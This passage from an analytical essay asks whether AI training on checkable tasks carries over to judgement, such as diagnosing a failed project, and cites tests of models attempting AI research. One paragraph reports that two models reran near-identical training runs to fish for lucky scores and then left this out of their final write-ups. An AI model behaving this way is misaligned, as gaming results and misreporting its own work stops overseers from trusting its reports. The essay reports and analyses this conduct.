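*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that leaves more to the model. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and asked them to invent a better way to train language models. It compared their results with a recent method, invented by people, that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that method's improvement, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training down, and Fable 5 achieved none. GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have got its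 result by copying older methods.

This result supports premise 7 less than it appears to, because the models failed at a checkable task, with a numerical score and freedom to run experiments. Later models had probably read about the human method and still didn't match it, so coming up with good ideas was evidently not the only difficulty. The test also used only one human invention for comparison, so it shows little about how often models would fail. Anthropic reports a much better result on another research problem, where Claude agents closed 97% of the gap between a weak result and an ideal one, compared with 23% for two human researchers. However, people had chosen that problem and written its scoring rules, and the agents' solution didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

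The models' accounts of their own work are more relevant to the billing project, because explaining why something worked is also a diagnosis. When they made little progress, both models reran almost identical training runs until chance produced a better number. Fable 5 described this in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final write-up barely mentioned the reruns, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups described their methods in detail, although the methods had very little effect. The write-ups misled readers mostly by omission, and a person had to check every result to discover this.

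### From these tests to a failed project

None of these tests has a model read the records of a collapsed project and explain why it collapsed. The crashing training jobs are closest in subject, and LMCA is closest in the kind of disagreement involved. Together they suggest which parts of diagnosis might improve with practice on other tasks. A model that has repaired thousands of bugs should be better at reading the billing system's logs, finding the defects and rerunning the software without the late code. This is likely because skill carried over easily from mathematics to programming in the experiment by Yin and colleagues. There is much less reason to expect the same practice to teach a model what the team would have done with the weeks it lost to late changes, or when to admit that nobody can tell.

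Premise 7 therefore holds, at least for small models, if developers train only on checkable tasks. In those models, about half of the possible improvement in open-ended answers didn't carry over on one benchmark, and about a quarter didn't on another. The premise doesn't hold if it means that almost nothing carries over. It also doesn't support the prediction that models will stay bad at judgement, because developers can train on judgement tasks too, and every measure here that tracks models over time shows improvement.

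A developer could fairly easily test directly whether the skill carries over. They could train one copy of a model only on bugs and mathematics, leave another copy unchanged, and have both write reports on twenty failed projects, using the project records and a stated purpose for each report. People who knew the projects would mark the reports without knowing which copy had written them. They would count factual errors and missing causes separately from how fairly each report treated rival explanations and how well it served its purpose. If the trained copy made fewer errors but its reports were no fairer or more useful, the developer would know that fairness and usefulness needed their own training.
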